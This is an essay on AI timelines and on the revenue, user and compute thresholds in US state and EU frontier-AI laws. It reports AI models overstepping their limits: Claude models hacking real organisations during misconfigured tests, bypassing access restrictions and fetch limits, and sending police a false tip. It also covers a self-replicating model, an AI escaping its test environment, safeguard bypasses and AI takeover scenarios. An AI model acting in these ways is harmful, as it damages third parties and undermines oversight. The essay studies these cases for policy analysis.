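Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect a shorter delay before AI becomes dangerous than before it accelerates the world economy. Accelerating the economy requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Political and military takeovers can be quicker, and he noted that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI seeking power might not even need a takeover if it could persuade the people in charge to keep ignoring those who wanted more safeguards, since its position would then improve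 with time.

Price might matter as much as speed, because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI has to be cheaper than a person before it can replace people on a large scale, but a would-be dictator who needs only one adviser could use an AI that costs much more. If an AI cost a million dollars a day to run, one could be well worth the price to a political faction, but a million of them would cost $365 trillion a year, about three times the output of the whole world.

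In another of his scenarios, rival superpowers keep their best AI research secret and refuse to sell it, so it doesn't produce the growth it could have. He also suggested that causing a catastrophe may be easier than speeding up growth. By his count, dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could accelerate the world economy. "Dozens" seems high, but the existence of nuclear powers makes it plausible that more actors could do the first than the second.

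His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. In the data he used, world economic growth was still on its old trend. The industrial revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. The people the Europeans had conquered had passed the point of no return well before then.

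Commenters on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disagree about whether growth was already unusually fast by 1700. A bigger problem here is that conquest was very profitable for the conquerors. Spain shipped home enormous amounts of silver, and the Dutch East India Company had been selling shares since 1602. The conquests support the claim that danger can come before an effect on *total output*, but anyone watching the conquerors' revenue would have had plenty of warning.

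Kokotajlo said that we shouldn't rely heavily on such analogies and that his arguments were not conclusive. The point of no return might come just as growth accelerated, or years later. He has still put the chance that world output will double in one year without first doubling over four years at about 85%, far above Christiano's 30%. Much of their disagreement depends on how closely the abilities needed for politics and war resemble those needed for ordinary work. The high correlations between AI benchmarks favour Christiano on that question. The delays are harder to measure, and Kokotajlo seems right that they are unlikely to be the same length.

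### Byrnes and an AI without a valuable predecessor

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo argued about what the systems just before a dangerous AI would be like. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI designed like the human brain, expects those systems to be close to worthless (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). He doubts that large language models will ever lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks a different kind of AI will, and he takes the human brain as proof that a suitable learning method exists.

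Language models learn mostly by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to learn more like AlphaZero, which began with only the rules of a board game and improved by playing itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person and very little more to go far beyond it. A general AI that learned this way would be unimpressive for most of its development. It would also have trouble attracting money before it became dangerous, because language models would already do everything it could do, and do it better.

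Once the new AI did anything impressive, Byrnes thinks it would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, and at most about two years. He guesses that someone could train an AI of human ability on a single gaming graphics card. The developers would then need little revenue, because they wouldn't be renting huge data centres. Their engineers would do better to spend their time improving the next version than turning the current one into a product. Byrnes therefore thinks the new AI probably won't go on sale before it becomes superintelligent.

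If Byrnes is right, a developer could go from irrelevant to extremely dangerous without ever having a customer. But the brain is evidence only that such a learning method is possible, not that the gap between the first useful version and a superhuman one is short. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that someone could have made years earlier, though he lists a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

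*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a different objection. It treats AI methods as a family tree, running from the neural networks of the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024, and considers how far back a new kind of AI would have to branch off. The brain is a neural network, so the new kind would very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning too. The more it shares with language models, the more likely today's large companies are to find it first, or at least notice it quickly.

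Even if Byrnes is right about everything, his finished system could do almost any job, so it wouldn't prove Hoel's reader wrong. Only its predecessors would lack economic value, and its builders would have earned no revenue before finishing it.

### Revenue, adoption and output in 2026

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Forecasters with excellent records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was about $65 billion in September, whereas *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company at $38 billion by then.

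The businesses that buy AI have seen less benefit from it. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to recent Census Bureau survey figures reported by Fortune. In McKinsey's annual survey of companies around the world, the share reporting any effect on profit was flat at 37%. *The companies getting the most from AI* (Estrada, 2026) contrasts that figure with nearly universal adoption among the companies surveyed. The two surveys' adoption figures differ partly because the Census Bureau's survey covers many small firms, while McKinsey's includes many large ones.

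The chief economist of Apollo Global, an investment company, is gloomier still. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes him as seeing no payoff outside the technology industry and "no signs of AI boosting productivity growth". His claim is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's 37%, unless most of those companies are technology firms or the effects are tiny. But Todd, who is much more optimistic about AI, agrees that it has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

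Some of the benefit may not show up in company accounts. *A striking finding this year* (Kelly, 2026) reports that McKinsey's researchers were struck by the gap between what individual workers gain from AI and what their employers gain. For example, a worker who finishes a report two hours early may just have an easier afternoon. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) also found that 32% of organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools, which saves them money but loses sales for software companies.

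Whose view these figures support depends on what we mean by value. Revenue supports Christiano's, since he expected systems well short of world-changing to be worth a lot of money. AI's ability to do work also supports his view, if we count helping with work as well as completing whole projects, which the Remote Labor Index measures. The effect on total output supports Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo. Output has hardly responded, although AI can now find and exploit software flaws and in September scored 94% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics on which Todd had forecast 32% by the end of the year.

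This doesn't refute Christiano, because his prediction allows output to look normal until quite late. Revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output. If revenue roughly measures AI's output and triples every year, it won't add more than one percentage point to world growth until the third year. The evidence from 2026 doesn't prove Kokotajlo right either, since as far as anyone can tell no point of no return has passed. It supports only his premise that output lags well behind new abilities.

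Byrnes expects language models to make money without being the dangerous kind of AI, so the evidence from 2026 can't do much to test his view. But the faster language models improve, the less likely it seems that another kind of AI will overtake them.

If danger means dangerous capability, it has come before any visible effect on national output, but not before revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were large businesses before they had models as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra or Mythos Preview.

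### Models that are dangerous before anyone can buy them

Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that AI prototypes would be much more advanced than anything on sale. Every model goes through a period, usually of weeks or months, when its developer can use it and customers can't.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was real. One case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before Anthropic released the model in February. Anthropic didn't discover the incident until August. To check for others, it scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no more cases as serious.

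The models in these tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. This is normal, because testers want to know what a model can do. But it means a model that can reach anything outside the test can be more dangerous during testing than after release.

Testers at AISI had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5. They asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic distinguishes Mythos 5 from its "general release models", so ordinary customers couldn't buy it.

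The incidents that Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

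Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the break-ins. They are also weaker evidence that a model can be dangerous before it is sold, because companies use their released models internally too. In one case, Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model already on sale to the public, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

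None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but they show that a model can cause trouble outside the company that developed it before it has earned any revenue, and that the company may not notice for months. But all of the models belonged to a business with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so the incidents don't show that a developer without revenue can be dangerous.

A company can pay for serious AI research without having customers. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. It hasn't shown the public any dangerous system, so its example doesn't show that danger can come before economic impact. But a revenue threshold wouldn't apply to such a company, however capable its models became.

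### Whether expected profit counts as value

Safe Superintelligence was clearly worth something to its investors. A start-up with a 2% chance of eventually making $500 billion has an expected profit of $10 billion, before discounting for the wait, and people will pay for a share of that. Even Anthropic depends heavily on such expectations. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus for the company's planned share sale also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion. A net loss can include accounting charges as well as money spent, but investors would still be buying the shares for expected future profits.

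In 2021, Christiano expected the world to be investing trillions of dollars in AI by the time it became really powerful, and Yudkowsky asked him whether the money would come from current profits or from the hope of future ones. Christiano answered that it would be largely hope, though he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions as well. If the hope of profits is enough to attract that much money, his prediction is more likely to come true, but the investment could arrive before useful AI has spread through the economy.

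Expected profit is good evidence that informed people think a system will be able to do valuable work, so it supports the claim made by Hoel's reader, which was about ability. It can't settle whether danger comes before economic *impact*, because a forecast of impact is not an impact. If forecasts counted, almost any promising AI project would have had an economic impact as soon as it found an investor.

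Investors' spending does affect the economy, though. Furman estimated that the AI boom had raised American output by about 0.6%, counting only the construction of data centres and the rise in share prices. So far, expectations of AI may have raised measured output more than the use of AI has.

Share prices would be a poor early warning of danger, even if they moved before revenue or output did, because they reflect how much money a company might make and hardly reflect how much harm it might do. Suppose a company will be worth $500 billion if all goes well, and there is a 10% chance that its AI causes a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless. Investors who understood this perfectly would still pay about $450 billion. They would pay the same for a harmless company with a 10% chance of going bankrupt. A secret government project has no shares, and a small team like the one Byrnes imagines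 might never need to sell any.

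## Laws triggered by revenue or number of users

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on the most advanced AI models, and most of the requirements in all three apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company without a product, such as Safe Superintelligence, would therefore be exempt from most of these requirements. The European Union's AI Act has no such revenue threshold, but a model's number of users can help bring it under stricter rules.

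### The two triggers in the American laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) first defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has used more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model, or has started training one and intends to use that many. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

The other trigger is revenue. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates are the companies that control it, those it controls, and those under the same control. Revenue from any business counts, so if a supermarket chain with $2 billion in sales owned a laboratory that had trained a frontier model, the laboratory would count as large even if it had never had a customer. If the chain held only a small stake, with no control, its sales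 wouldn't count.

So the revenue line measures the size of a business, which may have little to do with how valuable its AI is.

New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) originally had a different trigger, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the Act to match California's law. The governor signed the change on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same two triggers in almost the same words. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's duties and most of Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027.

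| Duty | Who has it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | All frontier developers | Yes | No | Yes |
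| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large ones only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for new models | Large ones only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large ones only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register with the state and share its costs | Large ones only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Large ones only | No | No | From 2028 |
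| Maximum fine per violation of the main duties | Large ones only | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The audit is the biggest difference between the states, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

A developer below the revenue line has to publish only a few basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, and the new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. None of this would help an outsider judge whether the model was dangerous.

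The duty to report incidents covers four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that somebody has already suffered harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests in 2026, nobody was injured, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report the break-ins under this definition.

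Smaller developers also face no fine under any of the three laws for breaking these duties. If a smaller developer concealed a fatal incident, it would be acting illegally, but California's attorney general couldn't fine it under SB 53. In California, an employee could still sue the company for retaliation.

Basing the threshold on the previous year's revenue delays coverage. Suppose a start-up releases a frontier model in February 2027, and its revenue rises from $40 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028, so it could sell the model for almost a year without publishing a safety framework. OpenAI reportedly earned less than $30 million in 2022. A few months later, it released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. A $500 million revenue threshold would not have covered the company at that point, and by most estimates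 neither would the compute threshold.

### How the EU Act uses reach

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with *systemic risk*. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act, as reproduced on the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, safety and fundamental rights.

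The European Commission's *Article 51* provides two ways to classify a model. The first is to show that it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The second is for the Commission to decide, using criteria in Annex XIII, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Two of those criteria concern users. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Annex, which predates the 2026 amendments, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular product could easily reach that number, since the EU has tens of millions of businesses. The number of registered individual users also counts, but the Annex sets no threshold for it. The other criteria include the model's training data, its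 test scores, how independently it can act and what tools it can use.

*Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria for systemic risk, so passing 10,000 business users doesn't by itself make a model a systemic risk. A simple translation model could have 10,000 business customers without coming close to triggering the strict rules.

The American laws impose their main duties only on developers with high revenue, however dangerous their models are. In the EU, having many users is only one of several reasons a model can fall under the strict rules, so a model with 50 users that took 10^26 operations to train is still covered. The Commission might look at a harmless model if the EU's user threshold is badly chosen, but a badly chosen revenue threshold in California leaves the developer of a dangerous model with few duties.

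The number of registered users is a poor measure of an open-weight model's reach. People can download, copy and share the weights without registering, so a free model might have a million users and almost none on record. The Commission would then have to rely on the other criteria.

The Act's duties also depend on a model being on the market. The definition of a provider, as reproduced by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, covers anyone who places a model on the market "whether for payment or free of charge". But according to SpringLex's *Annex XIII*, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A laboratory that kept its best model in-house for research would therefore probably avoid most of these duties.

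The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions and simplifications. The Commission's consolidated text from the same date shows no change to Article 51, so the 10^25 presumption and the Commission's power to add other models remain.

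### Why American lawmakers chose revenue

The $500 million revenue threshold was a late addition to SB 53. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. In early July 2025, SB 53 relied on compute alone. Later that month, a committee added a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

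By September the revenue threshold was $500 million. The committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), lists this change among several made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. Winning over opponents is a normal reason to change a bill, but it is unrelated to whether a company with $300 million in revenue can build a dangerous AI system.

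New York made a similar change. The version its legislature first passed covered developers based on their compute costs, and lawmakers agreed to replace this test with a threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought the Act into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). In both states, the final law uses a developer's revenue where an earlier proposal used its spending on a model.

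There are three main arguments for using revenue.

**A revenue threshold spares small firms.** According to SB 53's findings, the law should cover the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A safety framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity, outside testing and the risks of internal use. If this work cost $2 million a year, it would take at most 0.4% of a large frontier developer's revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million.

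**Revenue is fairly easy to check.** Companies already calculate it for tax and accounting purposes, and those with public shares have to publish it, whereas outsiders can usually only estimate training compute. California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the state's Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the law's definitions each year, including how simple a definition is, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether developers can tell in advance that it will apply to them. Revenue is a simple measure, but it is harder for outsiders to verify at private companies, which often keep their figures secret. New York partly solves this by publishing a list of the large developers that have registered.

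**A revenue or user threshold keeps the number of supervised firms small.** The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the law's definitions target a "select set of developers". A compute threshold alone may not keep that set small for long. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A small state office can read a dozen companies' frameworks carefully but would struggle with a hundred.

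None of these arguments depends on a correlation between economic value and danger. A legislator could think small developers are as dangerous as large ones and still exempt them because supervising them costs too much. But the exemption is much easier to defend if small developers are rarely dangerous, and that does depend on the correlation.

### The case against a revenue line

One objection to exempting companies with low revenue is that the compute threshold already spares small firms. SB 1047 paired its threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, and a company that can spend that much on one training run can presumably afford another $2 million for a safety framework. A start-up with a frontier model and $10 million in revenue may not have many customers yet, but it spends too much to be excused as a small business.

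Supporters of a revenue threshold can reply that training will get cheaper. If the price of compute fell by 30% a year, a $100 million training run would cost about $24 million after four years, and the compute threshold would start to cover firms that really are small. This is a good reason to test a company's resources in some way, but it doesn't justify ignoring money from investors.

A revenue threshold may also exempt a new laboratory because its only model is too dangerous to sell. This hardly matters for an established company. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview but still earned enough from other models to exceed the threshold many times over.

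The best argument for using revenue is that it roughly indicates how many people have access to a model. A company with $5 billion in sales probably has far more users than one with $5 million, so more people could misuse its model, and a mistake in its safeguards would have wider effects. This argument works fairly well for chatbots that people reach through the developer's own service. It fails for models whose weights are free to download, and for models that are stolen or escape their developer's control, since theft and escape don't require any customers. Even for chatbots, counting users, as the EU does, is a more direct measure of access than counting the sales of a whole corporate group.

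Defenders can also point out that probably almost no developers fall into the gap today. Nearly every developer known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a large company or part of one. On this view, the cutoff reduces safety only slightly now, and the state can move it later. California's legislature more or less took this position when it left smaller companies to a possible later law.

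Waiting is reasonable only if somebody would notice the danger in time. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, if the attorney general found that less wealthy developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, they would have had to report promptly to the legislature with a proposal. The attorney general could not have extended the law to those developers without the legislature's approval. The final law dropped this duty. The Department of Technology now reviews the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but it has no specific instruction to look for danger from developers below the revenue threshold.

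The department must consider whether the definition of a large frontier developer still applies to "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors is well-resourced by any ordinary standard, so the department could recommend counting investment or spending as well as revenue. That would remove the least defensible part of the exemption, which covers well-funded laboratories with little revenue, and still leave out small firms.

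### Five test cases

The table applies the laws to five cases and shows how much of what they miss is due to the revenue line.

| Case | Duties under the state laws | Duties under the EU Act | Main source of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large commercial laboratory selling a model trained with over 10^26 operations | All of them | The strict duties for systemic risk | No gap in who is covered |
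| A well-funded laboratory with a similar model but no product or revenue | Incident reports, no misleading statements and, in California and Illinois, protection for employees | Probably few until it releases the model | The revenue line in the states, and the market requirement in the EU |
| A university's biological design tool | None | Probably none | The compute threshold, and the limit to general-purpose models |
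| A free model that an attacker runs on one graphics card | None for that model | A few basic duties for its developer | The compute thresholds, and the developer's lack of control over copies |
| A military warning system | None | None | The exclusions for governments and military use, and the limit to general-purpose models |

Removing the revenue threshold would change the result only for the laboratory with no product, which would have to publish a safety framework and send California summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Those summaries are the state's main source of information about models that never go on sale. Currently only companies with high revenue have to send them, and a laboratory that uses its models only internally is unlikely to have high revenue. New York's law might not apply to this laboratory, since it covers only models developed, deployed or operating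 at least partly in the state.

Revenue makes no difference for the biological design tool. Even the largest training runs in Epoch AI's data on biology models fall far below the state threshold. The state laws would not cover a bigger tool either if it worked only with proteins or genomes, because they apply only to models designed for general use. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities. The EU's Annex XIII lists biological sequences as an input type to consider, but only for models that are already general-purpose.

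The state laws might apply to the tool indirectly. If a frontier agent used it to help design a weapon, the agent's developer would have to consider that risk, because SB 53's exclusion for harm done in combination with other software doesn't apply when the frontier model materially contributed. The law wouldn't cover a person who used the tool without a frontier model.

Qwen3.6-27B, the free model that copied itself between four countries in Palisade Research's experiment, is a good example of the attacker's model. It is exempt because it is too small; its developer, Alibaba, has revenue far above the $500 million threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters would need about 600 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, many times more than developers have typically reported using. It would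 need about 60 trillion to reach the EU's threshold.

The European Commission could still designate such a model if it found that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the largest models. Designation might make Alibaba more careful with its next release, but it wouldn't retrieve the copies people already had. The attacker is already breaking ordinary criminal law by hacking into computers, so a duty to publish a safety framework would hardly deter them.

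A modern AI version of Oko, the Soviet warning system, would be outside all four laws. New York and Illinois regulate only nongovernmental people and organisations. California's SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and the EU Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. If a private company supplied a frontier model for the warning system, it would still have its ordinary duties for that model. But it wouldn't have to assess the risk that the American government, acting lawfully, would rely on the model's warnings and launch missiles by mistake. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

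## Other ways to decide which AI systems to oversee

Removing the revenue threshold would bring a well-funded laboratory with no product under the main duties of the state laws, but it wouldn't affect a university's biological design tool or a free model on an attacker's graphics card. Lawmakers might cover those two cases with a different trigger, such as the compute used to build a model, its abilities in tests, its developer's research spending, or possession of an item on a list of hazards. The table applies each trigger alone to the five test cases.

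| Case | Compute above 10^26 | Dangerous ability in tests | High research spending | Possession of a listed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | If its model is listed |
| Well-funded laboratory with no product | Yes | Only if testers get access | Yes | If its model is listed |
| University's biological design tool | No | Only if somebody tests it | No | If the tool is listed |
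| Free model on an attacker's graphics card | No | Before release at best | The developer, but not the attacker | Both, if the model is listed |
| Military warning system | No | No | No | No |

All four triggers miss the military warning system, because its danger comes from the missiles and not from the program.

### Training compute

A developer has to plan how much compute to use before training begins, so a compute threshold can apply before a model exists. Revenue and test results come too late for that. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large training runs need scarce resources, which regulators can track, and that the size of a run has roughly predicted how capable the model will be. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) judged compute the most attractive cost-based threshold, but thought it worked best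 alongside other measures.

Governor Newsom objected to relying on model size when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill, in September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

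The design tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red suggest that Newsom's worry about small models was reasonable. But it was a reason to add a rule for small models, and his veto left California with no rule for large ones either. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and still leaves out small models.

Compute has also become a worse guide to large general-purpose models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, that figure covers later stages of training as well as the main run. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still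 have used more.

Kaplan attributes the efficiency to better training methods. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of his examples, in which the later stages of training explain the differences in capability. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the main training run, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

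Some of SB 53's duties apply to each frontier model separately. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it counts as a large frontier developer and needs a safety framework. But it doesn't have to publish the required facts about a new model below the threshold, or report incidents involving that model, however capable it is.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how, in that incident, an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. In California, the threshold may not be the only reason, because most kinds of reportable incident there require somebody to have been hurt.

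A fixed compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. In two years, developers could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 1.1×10^25 operations, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push many models above the threshold that were unremarkable by the standards of the time.

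McCandlish says Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, although it expects to be affected more than most of its rivals. That threshold would cover the efficient Claude models, but not the free model that copied itself between four countries, or even the largest biology models in Epoch AI's data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A separate threshold is a sensible way to cover specialised models, but it is still based on size, and a small model may be more hazardous than a large one.

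### Tested capability

Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to find out whether it is dangerous. The American government began building a testing system in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 told agencies to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities. A model that did well enough would become a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then voluntarily give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

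The government used a much stronger power ten days after the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from everyone, days after unveiling them. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic traced the government's concern to researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Fable 5 became widely available again at the end of June, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations approved by the government.

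Officials acted on evidence about what a model could do once somebody had bypassed its safeguards, not on Anthropic's revenue or training compute. Such evidence indicates danger much more directly than any financial measure does. But it existed only because Amazon's researchers had decided to examine Fable 5. A free model from an unknown group would probably not have received the same attention.

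It is hard to decide which models to test. If a thorough test cost $100,000, testing the 1,196 biology models in Epoch AI's database would cost about $120 million. The website Hugging Face hosts more than a million free models of all kinds. Officials therefore need a cheap way to choose, and the cheapest measures are compute, revenue and spending. Capability tests can correct the mistakes of those measures only for models that somebody selects for testing.

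Experts can also choose which AI systems to oversee by subject, such as biology. A government could repeat the Global Risk Index's survey of biological tools every year and test only the shortlisted tools in depth. The 2026 executive order would not lead to such a program, because its definition depends on hacking ability, and a model that designs biological viruses may have none.

The government had still not published its framework in October. That month, Conner (2026) described the result in *The Many Open Questions* as a licensing system in practice and found it unclear which models it covered. In August, the policy group ARI (2026) had complained that officials were regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).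 Developers have little ability to challenge a classification they disagree with, according to the legal site WSGR Data Advisor.

Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable because a developer that knew them exactly could train its model to pass. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on compute or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic would separate the decision to supervise a model from the decision to block it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale of SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

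Tests can also miss dangerous abilities. Booz Allen warns that testing a model alone understates the risk, because attackers use it with other software and tools. The builders of the self-spreading worm, for example, added software to make up for a weak model's mistakes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's researchers found abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. A capability trigger also needs more upkeep than a revenue threshold, with new tests every few months rather than an occasional adjustment.

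### Spending on research

Most debates about AI law are about whether to regulate models or their uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead. Bank supervisors do something similar when they examine a whole bank rather than approve each loan.

Regulating the company has a clear advantage when models change quickly. Anthropic's models fall on both sides of the 10^26 threshold, but the same staff build them and the same security team protects their weights. A rule on the company would cover all of its models, including those it never releases. Companies would also find it harder to avoid such a rule by training several models just below a threshold.

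A rule on large companies needs a measure of size, and spending on AI research is a better one than revenue. Suppose a laboratory funded by investors spends $700 million a year on research but has no customers. A threshold of $500 million would exempt it if the rule measured revenue, but cover it if the rule measured research spending. Spending also rises before a model is ready, while revenue usually rises afterwards.

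The main difficulty is defining research. A company could describe an experiment as product development, or rent chips through a partner. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) discusses the same problem in a proposal to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models. Westover and Sheffield expect companies to relabel their work, and note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does.

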